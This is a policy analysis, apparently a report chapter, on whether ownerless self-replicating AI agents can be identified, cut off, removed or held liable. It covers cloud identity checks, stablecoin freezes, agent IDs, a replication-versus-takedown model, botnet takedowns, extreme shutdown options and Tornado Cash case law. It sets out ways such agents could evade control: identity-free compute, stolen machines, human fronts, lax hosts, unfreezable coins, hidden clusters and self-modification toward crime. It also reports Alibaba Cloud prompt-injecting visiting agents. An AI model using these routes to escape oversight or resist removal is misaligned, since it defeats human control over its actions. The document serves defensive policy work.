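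In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, in order to stop foreign attackers from using American services (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the department could also have restricted or banned dealings with particular foreign customers, or whole jurisdictions, after finding abuse. The hosting industry's i2Coalition (2024) objected that the rule had no coherent scope and gave companies too little guidance on what counted as an adequate check.

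The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Even if enacted, the rule would have covered only foreign customers. An agent has no nationality, so the rule would have applied to it only through whoever opened its account.

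A newer American rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centers now need a license to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies that are based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the government wants to stop customers from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips in a third country. The rule may not cover an ownerless agent, since an agent has no headquarters and one rented GPU is unlikely to count as significant. But data centers can hardly comply without finding out who owns their large customers, so the rule may also spread identity checks.

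Size thresholds are a common weakness of these plans. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require checks only for customers who rent enough computing to train the most advanced models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. A GPU doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand agents with a GPU each would together reach it in under ten months, but nobody would notice unless somebody added up their accounts. A threshold low enough to catch a single agent would also cover students who rent a GPU for a weekend.

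### Hosts that serve criminals

Some companies sell criminals "bulletproof" hosting, promising to ignore complaints and police requests. Governments have begun to sanction these companies. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that LockBit's affiliates had used. Sanctions can hurt a host because most of its suppliers, such as network operators and payment companies, don't want to risk prosecution for one customer.

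Like darknet vendors, the hosts can react to enforcement by moving. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, in July 2025. In November it sanctioned Hypercore, a British-registered company that Aeza had allegedly used to move its infrastructure and evade the first sanctions. An ownerless agent that rented from such a host might have to move too.

### Renting without an account

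Decentralized networks such as io.net and Akash are the clearest gap in cloud identity checks, but the gap is small so far. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, reports that io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, a number that fake sign-ups inflated in 2024. Only about 2,000–7,000 are active on a typical day. Akash earned about $1 million from rentals in the first quarter of 2025, enough to keep only about 230–460 GPUs running around the clock at $1–2 an hour each.

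These networks could therefore host a few hundred agents, far fewer than online criminals could afford to run. They could grow if demand rose, although some depend heavily on subsidies. Chutes, the leading part of a network called Bittensor, pays its computing providers 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers. An agent could benefit from the subsidized prices while they last, but many providers would presumably leave if the tokens lost their value.

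Wu also finds that most of the machines are in rich countries, where governments could regulate their owners. An owner may be unable to see what a customer runs in sealed hardware, but can still refuse to rent to a customer without an identity. A rule requiring owners to refuse would be much harder to enforce against thousands of small owners than against a few large cloud companies.

### Access to models

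AI companies can also turn customers away. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. A company can close an account when it notices abuse.

These checks may not reach the final user. Qu and colleagues point out that services such as OpenRouter sell access to language models for cryptocurrency. If a reseller doesn't identify its customers, the AI company knows only the reseller. The company could require resellers to run the same checks, but it would depend on them to do so honestly.

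Open-weight models limit account checks more firmly, because nobody needs an account to run one. If the best open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, account checks would delay an ownerless agent's access to a given level of hacking ability by less than a year. That delay would still give defenders time to fix software, and an agent with an older model would find it harder to compete for work.

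### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer can freeze money because it controls the smart contract that records who owns the coins. The issuer adds a wallet's address to a list, and the contract then rejects any payment from that address, even one signed with the wallet's secret keys. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, freeze coins at the request of sanctions authorities, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

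Tether froze about $3.3 billion from 2023 to 2025 and Circle froze about $109 million, according to AMLBot, a company that screens cryptocurrency payments. Circle generally waits for a legal order, while Tether acts on more requests from police. Together they froze about $1.1 billion a year, roughly 2% of the approximately $50 billion in cryptocurrency crime, excluding sanctioned entities, that Chainalysis counted for 2025. The comparison is rough because some of that crime used coins other than Tether's and Circle's. Even so, 2% is about ten times the share of criminal money that governments seize or freeze across the financial system.

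Freezes can come too late. AMLBot found that Tether froze wallets in two steps, and that since 2017 owners had moved about $78 million between the first step and the second. In one case the delay was 44 minutes. An agent that monitors its wallet continuously could react faster than most people.

An issuer also needs a reason to freeze a wallet. If an ownerless agent earned its money by translating documents, the issuer would have no victim's report or court order to act on. A delegation agreement would have to make the lack of an owner a sufficient reason, and somebody would still have to show that the wallet had no owner.

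### Exchanges, and coins that nobody can freeze

Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money generally have to check their customers' identities. American guidance from 2013 puts this duty on businesses that exchange or issue virtual currency and exempts people who only use it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that an agent that pays other agents directly from its own wallet counts as a user. If the agent never needs dollars or euros, it may never face an exchange's identity check.

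This makes exchanges a better choke point against criminals. A ransomware gang can store its income in a wallet for years, but its members can't easily pay rent or buy cars with it. Marino and Juels note that users can get around the controls through exchanges with weak checks, countries with little regulation, and mixers, which hide where money came from. American regulators extended the money-transmission rules to mixers in 2019, an approach that led to the Tornado Cash prosecutions.

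An agent could swap its USDC for bitcoin, which has no issuer that can freeze it, or for a stablecoin with a more decentralized design, such as DAI. Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute had 36 language models make monetary decisions in 9,000 scenarios without suggesting a currency. The models chose stablecoins for 53% of payments but bitcoin for 79% of long-term savings. The institute promotes bitcoin, so someone else should repeat the test, but the result suggests that an agent might put its savings beyond an issuer's reach without trying to avoid a freeze.

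Holding bitcoin is risky for an agent with thin margins. If the price fell by 20%, an agent with $1,000 of savings in bitcoin would lose $200. It would need more than six weeks to earn that back at the $32 weekly surplus in the blogging example.

### Payments between machines

The web's original rules included a code, 402, for "Payment Required", but small online payments never caught on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* attributes this to the effort of deciding whether each page is worth a few cents. Software can make such decisions almost instantly, and a payment standard called x402 has revived the idea of small payments. A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment, and the website delivers the page or service. The payments are overwhelmingly in stablecoins.

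x402 does not require the payer to prove who it is. The website learns which wallet paid, but not whether a person or company is responsible for it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced with a group of payment companies, instead uses signed records showing that a user authorized a purchase. A seller who insisted on such a record would have some evidence of a responsible person, but it could be a false identity, and sellers who want the business can accept x402 without one.

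Circle and Tether issue the coins used in most x402 payments, so they could still freeze a particular wallet. Governments could also require large sellers to ask for an identity before accepting a payment. But an issuer might hesitate to exclude every unidentified agent, because agents could become a large market and a rival issuer might accept them.

### Giving agents an identity

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an ID, somewhat like an aircraft's tail number. The ID would contain a unique code and could link to safety documents, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the copy or were created by it. If a fraudster's agent launched ten others to make scam calls, an investigator could follow the links back to the first one.

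*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent. The agent's ID does not have to name them, and only authorized parties would need to see the name, much as a license plate lets police find a car's owner without telling other drivers who it is. The paper also suggests separate channels for agents' traffic, so that a website could block agents while an AI worm is spreading and still serve people.

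Existing blockchain registries are weaker. Under a standard called ERC-8004, an agent's registration points to a card that describes it, and the agent's own side supplies the card's claims. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent that is harder to fake. Its neural network is calculated from its secret key, so the blockchain rejects an impostor with a different network. The agent ran for 2.36 days, but its network had only 416 weights, compared with billions in a language model. The method can show which agent acted, but an investigator would still need to find out who is responsible for it.

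*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* recommends limits that take effect without waiting for an agent to get a bad reputation. A spending cap would limit how much an agent could spend, and a "circuit breaker" would automatically suspend an agent that spent much faster than usual. A $1,000 cap would have prevented the accidental $450,000 tip and the theft of $100,000 from AIxbt. These limits mainly protect agents whose owners want them. An ownerless agent could create a wallet without a cap, or spread its spending across several capped wallets, unless sellers refused to deal with such wallets.

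### Why would an ownerless agent register?

If registration requires a responsible person, an ownerless agent cannot register honestly. A registry would be meant to identify the agents that have owners, so that honest services could refuse the rest.

Chan and Kolt expect governments, online services and large customers to create demand for IDs. A bank could require one for a large transfer, and a website could slow down visitors that have no ID and fail a test for being human. Secure web connections became the norm in a similar way, because browsers warned people about sites without them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal to reward registration with legal protections for the company that deploys the agent.

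*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further, proposing that agents that take economically significant actions be required to register and show credentials, and that businesses be required to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. The 2024 paper on IDs is more cautious and recommends that services still admit agents without an ID, because nobody yet knows the wider effects of IDs. This would do much less to shut out ownerless agents, but would also do less damage if the registry worked badly.

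Refusing to buy from an agent could work better than refusing to sell to it. An agent needs only one company to rent it a server, but every lost customer reduces its income. The blogging agent earns $200 a week and spends $168, so it would start losing money if customers responsible for more than 16% of its income insisted on registration. If its costs fell 13-fold and its income stayed the same, it could lose more than 90% of that income and still cover its costs. Cheaper AI would therefore weaken this pressure from customers, although competition would probably also reduce the agent's income.

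Credentials are also useful only if the issuer checks what it certifies. Chan and Wei cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because dishonest sites had more to gain from certification.

### Stolen machines, human fronts and lax countries

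An agent on a stolen machine avoids the identity check for renting computing power. If it also uses the owner's accounts, its activity will appear to come from the owner, and investigators may suspect them first. Better security on household devices and company networks would help more than another identity check. The agent would still need a way to spend any money it earned.

A person hired as a front could pass an identity check for an agent. AI models failed the one in RepliBench, but Qu and colleagues point to platforms such as RentaHuman, where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. Each front would give the police someone to question and a payment to trace. But some fronts might not realize what they were helping, and hiring a replacement could be cheap.

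These controls are a weakest-link problem, because a host in one lax jurisdiction can serve customers everywhere. Other countries could cut off that host. They could also restrict dealings with the whole jurisdiction, as the 2024 American proposal would have allowed and much as international blacklists do in finance. They would be more likely to do this to a small country than to a major trading partner.

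Each of these routes leaves an agent with less money for growth, because it has to hire people, pay a risky host extra or keep replacing the stolen machines it loses.

### Costs to everyone else

*How to Count AIs* says that people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks, but this would be hard to guarantee if businesses could not tell people from agents. An unregistered agent could claim to be human, and tests designed to detect software are already unreliable. A business that was liable for serving unregistered agents would have a reason to make all its customers prove who they are.

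Chan and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Thieves could steal the records that link agents to people, and governments could misuse them. The earlier paper adds that people who run their own agents might lose access to services if registration were designed only for large companies.

Policing agents can also mean spying on their owners. To detect abuse, Alibaba Cloud asked visiting AI agents for their operating instructions and for data from the computers they ran on. After the practice became public, the company said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). An agent that complied could have revealed its owner's private files to the company.

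### Fewer agents, or none?

Qu and colleagues argue that central control affects how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. This seems right, but how common the agents are matters a great deal. The blogging example shows how much a small rise in costs could slow them down, if each agent has to save enough to pay for a copy's first week:

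| Rise in costs | Weekly surplus | Weeks to save for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $32.00 | 5 |
| 5% | $23.60 | 7 |
| 10% | $15.20 | 12 |
| 15% | $6.80 | 28 |
| 20% | None | Never |

Controls could therefore hold back the growth of ownerless agents without catching every one, as long as they raised the agents' costs faster than technical progress lowered them. That could preserve human influence over the economy, but it would not rule out a single catastrophic act.

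Qu and colleagues suggest preventive measures such as watching for unusual automated purchases of computing and making fully automated participation more expensive. But they observe that account suspensions and changes to platform rules give developers a reason to make their agents less dependent on any one company. Stricter controls could therefore leave fewer agents, each harder to remove.

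## Can a spreading population of agents be removed?

Defenders could probably keep a spreading population of AI agents small if they removed copies faster than new ones appeared, but finding every copy would be much harder. Since 2021 police have disrupted many networks of infected computers, and several came back within months. Extreme measures that might reach every copy at once, such as shutting down the internet, could do more damage than the agents do.

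### The race between copying and removal

Qu and colleagues treat an agent and its copies as a single lineage. Closing one server matters little once others are running, so the lineage's survival depends on two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which a copy produces new working copies, and λ_takedown is the rate at which copies disappear. The lineage tends to grow as long as λ_spawn is higher than λ_takedown.

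Suppose that, on average, each copy makes another every 10 days and lasts 12 days. The population grows by 1/10 − 1/12, or about 1.7%, a day and doubles in about 42 days. If each copy lasts only 8 days, the population shrinks by 2.5% a day and halves in about 28 days. Starting from 1,000 copies, the growing population would pass 400,000 within a year. The shrinking population would fall to a single copy in about nine months.

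Chance also affects whether small lineages survive. Even when copies last 12 days, a lineage that starts with one copy has about an 83% chance of dying out, because that copy may disappear before it has made enough others. If copying and removal happen at random, this chance is the removal rate divided by the copying rate, (1/12)/(1/10). It falls to about 16% with ten copies at the start and to about 1% with 25. Early removal is therefore far more effective than late removal. But if ten people each launched one agent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one lineage lasted.

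The condition also means that defenders have to remove the average copy before it has replaced itself. The table applies this to the blogging agent from earlier sections, to Palisade Research's chain of hacked servers, and to WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files around the world in 2017.

| Example | Average time to make one copy |
|---|---|
| Blogging agent with costs 10% higher | 85 days |
| Blogging agent | 37 days |
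| WannaCry | 1.7 hours |
| Palisade Research's chain of servers | 54 minutes |

The blogging agent is slow because it has to save money for each copy's first week. A hosting company's fraud team might well find it in 37 days, and any control that raises its costs gives the team more time. Nobody can investigate a worm by hand in under two hours. The Palisade figure comes from a single success in an easy test, so real copying would probably be slower.

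### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, there is always another machine to move to. Suppose instead that only 60,000 machines are suitable and that a copying attempt fails if the target already has a copy. Copying then slows as the machines fill up. If each copy lasts 12 days, the population levels off at 10,000, a sixth of the machines.

After an owner deletes a copy of an agent, another copy can get into the same machine unless the owner also fixes the flaw that let the first one in. Each machine fixed this way is one fewer that the population can spread to, and it can eventually run out of them.

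Many copies can also disappear at once, for example if a model provider closes all their accounts on the same day or a company freezes a wallet they share. Such a sweep delays the population's growth but does not change the underlying rates. If it removed 90% of a population that doubles every 42 days, the population would return to its earlier size in about four and a half months.

Defenders can study one captured copy and search other machines for the same traces. Surviving copies can change their methods, although Qu and colleagues point out that agents that modify themselves often break things that used to work. A lineage that changed quickly would be harder to recognize, but more of its copies would probably fail on their own.

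### Emotet, Qakbot and Operation Endgame

Botnets provide the longest record of removal. Criminals used Emotet, one of the largest, to install other criminals' software on infected machines. In January 2021, police in several countries took over its servers and used them to send out an update that deleted Emotet from infected computers in April. Emotet was back by November, with help from another botnet, Trickbot.

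The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. With a court's permission, it redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and made infected computers download a program that removed the malware. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers. It announced no arrests, and new emails spreading Qakbot appeared that December.

Courts have also approved removals that did not involve taking control of a botnet. In April 2021 the FBI deleted hackers' back doors from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners beforehand. The FBI did not fix the flaw the hackers had used, so they could return to any server whose owner had not updated it. An American warrant would also be little help in removing copies of an agent from computers abroad.

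Operation Endgame, a European-led campaign against malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer, has had four main phases:

| Phase | Servers | Domains | Malware targeted, among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | Bumblebee, Trickbot |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | Bumblebee, Trickbot, Qakbot, DanaBot |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium |
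| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey |

Some malware has returned after operations against it. The second phase of Operation Endgame targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* lists Qakbot among the targets, almost two years after the FBI's operation against it. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reports that DanaBot also resurfaced later.

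Police have caught few of the people responsible. Fortune (2024) reported four arrests in the first phase, and police arrested the main suspect behind VenomRAT in November 2025. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that the May 2025 phase produced 20 arrest warrants, but a suspect named in a warrant can still rebuild.

Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that the June 2026 phase recovered 27 million sets of stolen data. Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame* reports that Microsoft had linked StealC and Amadey to more than 140,000 infected computers over two weeks that May. Two years of takedowns had not ended this kind of crime. It might have been much worse without them, but the number of servers seized does not measure the difference.

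A population of AI agents may be harder to remove than a botnet, but less likely to return. Infected computers in a botnet wait for orders, so whoever takes over the control servers can order them to delete the malware. A copy of an agent that has its own model may not need orders, and it could ignore any that lacked the right cryptographic signature. Botnets came back because people rebuilt them. If defenders removed every copy of an ownerless agent, nobody would be left to restart it unless someone had saved its files.

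### WannaCry and the decline of worms

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, examined 17 major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023. Thirteen took place from 1999 to 2004 and only two after 2008. Some of the damage estimates in the data behind this list are very doubtful, but GovAI believes the decline is real.

Software companies did more to bring it about than the people who hunted for infected machines. Microsoft introduced regular security updates and better spam filtering in 2003. In 2004 it changed the default settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with current updates rose from 5% to 90%. In the model, these measures mostly reduced the rate of copying.

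The two later attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, both came in 2017, after the leak of hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. A fix for the flaw the attacks used had been available for one to two months, but many owners had not installed it.

The WannaCry worm infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. Before encrypting a computer's files, it checked whether a meaningless web address led to a live page, and if so it left the files alone. A security researcher registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. It is unclear why WannaCry's makers included this check, and defenders cannot count on the next worm having one.

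WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that pace, the worm would have needed 13 more hours to reach the roughly 400 million computers that could have been vulnerable if nobody had installed the fix. GovAI calculates damage of $3.9 trillion on this basis but considers the figure much too high. The worm would have slowed as it ran out of new machines, and owners would have had time to disconnect theirs. A company that has already stopped work because 10% of its computers are infected also loses less when the other 90% are infected too.

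GovAI compared this calculation with several others, including scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's that put losses at $85–193 billion. It concluded that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused about $100 billion in damage in 2017. The real WannaCry attack caused roughly $1–4 billion in damage, and NotPetya roughly $10 billion. The worst case might be smaller today, because newer versions of Windows are harder to infect and security software is better at detecting unusual activity.

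The estimate covers only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release. Updates would still help against an AI-driven worm like the University of Toronto's, but owners would have to fix many flaws instead of one.

### Would hidden agents survive?

In its 2024 work on rogue replication, METR argued that authorities would find it impractical to shut down agents spread across many hidden clusters of machines. The agents could hide their identities and internet traffic much as criminals do. If the clusters had separate accounts and wallets, finding one might not lead investigators to the rest.

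Criminals can already buy some of this concealment. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes a service that allegedly let customers route their traffic through malware-infected devices in 102 countries. Authorities in eight countries acted against the service in March 2026, so an agent that relied on such a service could suddenly lose its concealment.

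One reply to METR is that the advanced chips needed to run the best models are concentrated in large data centers. Governments could track these chips and require their owners to look for unauthorized agents. This would work best against large models, because a small one such as Qwen3.6-27B needs only one GPU, and far more people own a single GPU than a data center.

Running a large model is also conspicuous. A thousand GPUs drawing 700 watts each use 0.7 megawatts, about as much as several hundred homes. Copying the larger Qwen model's 119 GB of weights creates far more traffic than copying WannaCry, which was only a few megabytes. But an agent that rents one machine in a busy data center looks much like any other customer.

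Defenders can also use AI, openly and on far more computers, to search their own software for flaws and watch networks for signs of copying. How much this helps depends partly on who gets the best models first. GovAI asked a small group of security experts and forecasters about giving trusted defenders a model four months before anyone could download it. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough, and the slow response to the 2017 fix supports their doubt.

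METR is probably right that some copies could hide for a long time, but the replies are more persuasive about how many could do so and how capable they would be. An agent that avoids data centers has to run a smaller or slower model, which makes it harder for the agent to earn money and compete. Still, a few hidden copies might be enough for a catastrophic attack.

### Three extreme options

If ordinary removal failed, a government might try to stop every copy at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, considers three measures that the United States might take alone at short notice. It assumes that an AI has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the government or humanity.

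The most violent measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics on the ground, but one explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the mainland United States would take 50–100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the result would be uncertain, because a building with metal siding and no windows can cut the field tenfold, and data centers may have similar protection. The pulse could also cripple the power grid that people need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

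Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but the internet has no single off switch. Vermeer examines three ways to attempt it:

- Routing: the largest networks could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between them. Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- Web addresses: the system that translates names into numerical addresses depends on 12 organizations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Shutting down their servers would take about a day to have its full effect because other computers keep copies of the records. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
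- Physical connections: there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10–20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic but not stop it.

All three could slow the AI's spread, but none would delete any copies. People would have to organize the removal without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled with the same outage.

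The third option is to fight the rogue AI with specialized AI. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because the hunters could use whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But these tools do not exist yet. A hunter under tight human control might be too slow or limited to win, and one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI.

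Vermeer's pessimism applies to these global, last-minute measures. The study deliberately leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to a particular data center, and says they would probably be better when the targets are known. It also recommends that countries plan a joint response before a crisis, which would give them more options than the United States has alone.

### Knowing what to fight

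A government also has to know that it is dealing with an ownerless agent. RAND tested this in a two-hour exercise that it ran four times with different groups, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Participants played senior US officials advising the president. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and researchers and analysts filled the rest.

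The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. Participants favored very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China.
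- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to secure networks and stop it from spreading.

The United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Wrongly blaming China could therefore start a conflict with a country whose help was essential. Participants wanted a faster way to trace such attacks and a private channel, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI with China.

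In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. Many thought it might now be nearly impossible to respond effectively. They also found that the government had no good way to shut down selected machines, because it didn't know which were most vulnerable and it would need help from the companies that made or ran them.

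The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the scenario and made the agents very capable. Its one-week delay is still a useful test, because a population that doubles every 42 days would grow by only about 12% in that time, while a worm as fast as WannaCry could run out of new targets within a day. Against a fast worm, the most useful measures are those that make sense regardless of who is responsible. Smith and colleagues report that participants suggested several, including isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

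## Who answers in law when no owner can be found?

Courts look for a person behind an AI agent, and there are usually several candidates: whoever launched it, developed its model, hosts it or profits from it. If investigators can't find any of these people or prove a case against them, a court can still act against the agent's money and machines, as courts have long done with ships and the proceeds of crime. Making AI agents legal persons would do little about those that hide, and could help their makers escape blame.

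### Four people to blame

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 similarly bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

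These rules prevent people from blaming the software, but a victim still has to connect the harm to a particular person. The usual claim against the person who launched the agent would be negligence, which means that the launcher failed to take reasonable care and this caused harm that a sensible person could have foreseen. Qu and colleagues argue that such a claim becomes difficult once an agent has produced offspring, changed its strategies and altered its own parameters, because its behavior may no longer resemble anything its maker designed.

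An agent's later changes seem a bigger obstacle to holding its launcher liable than its copying does. Someone who builds an agent to copy itself can hardly claim that the copies were a surprise. But if a fifth-generation copy has switched to another model, rewritten its instructions and taken up extortion, the launcher could plausibly say that nobody expected it. That excuse will weaken as more researchers warn that self-funding agents may drift into crime.

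A claim against the model's developer would probably rest on product liability, which requires a defect that caused the harm. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit of this kind, brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. That chatbot was a company's own service, whereas the developer of an open-weight model could argue that someone else had retrained it to refuse fewer requests. Under the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer, but there may be no such person if the agent modified itself.

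Hosting companies are easier to find, but their liability usually depends on what they knew. In the EU, a host is generally not liable for storing illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. In 2023, the US Supreme Court similarly ruled that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing ISIS supporters with the same service as everyone else. Sealed hardware would strengthen a host's claim of ignorance, because the host cannot see what the agent is doing. A police warning would defeat that claim, but the agent might then move to a host that hadn't been warned.

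The remaining candidate for liability is whoever profits from the agents. A money laundering charge generally requires some awareness that the money came from crime, but a victim suing to recover a gain may not have to prove any fault. The evidence against a suspected profiteer depends largely on how the wallets are arranged. Qu and colleagues point out that if every copy shares one wallet with the developer, the developer can hinder the agents by withdrawing the money. The shared wallet would therefore be evidence of control as well as profit. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, tracing the payments will not identify anyone.

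### Tornado Cash and property that nobody owns

Courts have already had to rule on software that its makers cannot stop. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency. The Treasury alleged that the service had helped launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. It relied mainly on a 1977 law that lets the government block property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favor.

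The ruling turned on how the service's makers had given up control. Molly White, who writes about cryptocurrency, quotes the central passage: more than a thousand volunteers took part in a "trusted setup ceremony" that permanently removed anyone's ability to update or delete the code. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, set out what followed from this:

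- The unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude anyone from using them.
- They were not contracts in the legal sense, because there was nobody on the other side to agree to anything.
- They were not a service, because a service requires human effort.

A lower court had compared the software to a vending machine, which also deals with customers automatically. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit answered that a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). The Fifth Circuit (2024) called the government's concerns about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" but left it to Congress to update the law.

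The Treasury did not appeal. It told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and argued that this made the lawsuit moot. The users still wanted a judgment, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, and in April 2025 the trial court granted it and barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions against Tornado Cash. One of the developers, Roman Semenov, remained on the list, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

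An ownerless agent would probably get less protection from this ruling than Tornado Cash did. Anyone can use the Tornado Cash contracts, but only someone with the keys can use an agent's wallet, and someone owns the server the agent runs on. Two legal gaps could still protect the agent. The 1977 law covers foreign interests, and an agent with no owner may have no nationality. Also, if a service requires human effort, an ownerless agent that translates documents for money may not be providing one.

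The ruling also gives developers who want to keep their software out of the Treasury's reach an awkward incentive to give up control of it. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the ruling would seem not to protect organizations that keep some control over their software. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* cites legislation that requires DAOs' smart contracts to be amendable, so a DAO that complies may expose itself to sanctions.

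### The developers on trial

A Dutch court drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology. Alexey Pertsev said that the way Tornado Cash worked made it impossible for him to prevent criminals from using it. The District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024) replies that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. The court linked $1.2 billion of the money that passed through the service to 36 thefts and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

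The court convicted Pertsev for more than releasing code that nobody could change. He had also discussed the thefts in chat groups and kept improving the service until his arrest. Someone who launched an agent and never touched it again would leave prosecutors much less evidence of that kind.

Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether a developer who can't change the code should answer forever for what other people do with it. She compares Tornado Cash to a getaway car, whose manufacturer nobody prosecutes. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, by the DeFi Education Fund, which supports Pertsev, reports that he left detention in early 2025 and that the appeal might be heard in 2027.

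How much control Pertsev had over the service will be important in his appeal. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) relies on the account of one person who attended a preparatory hearing. According to that person, prosecutors said most transactions went through the service's website, which the developers could change. Their evidence was 123 records collected from a single intermediary over one week, which the defense called too small a sample.

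In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Like the Dutch case, the conviction concerned the running of a business. It offers little guidance on a person who launches software and walks away.

De Boer's comparison with a car is weaker for AI agents. A driver decides to use a car for a robbery, and a thief decides to send money through Tornado Cash, but nobody directs an ownerless agent. If the person who launched it isn't responsible for its choices, it is hard to see who would be.

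### Ooki DAO, served through a chat box

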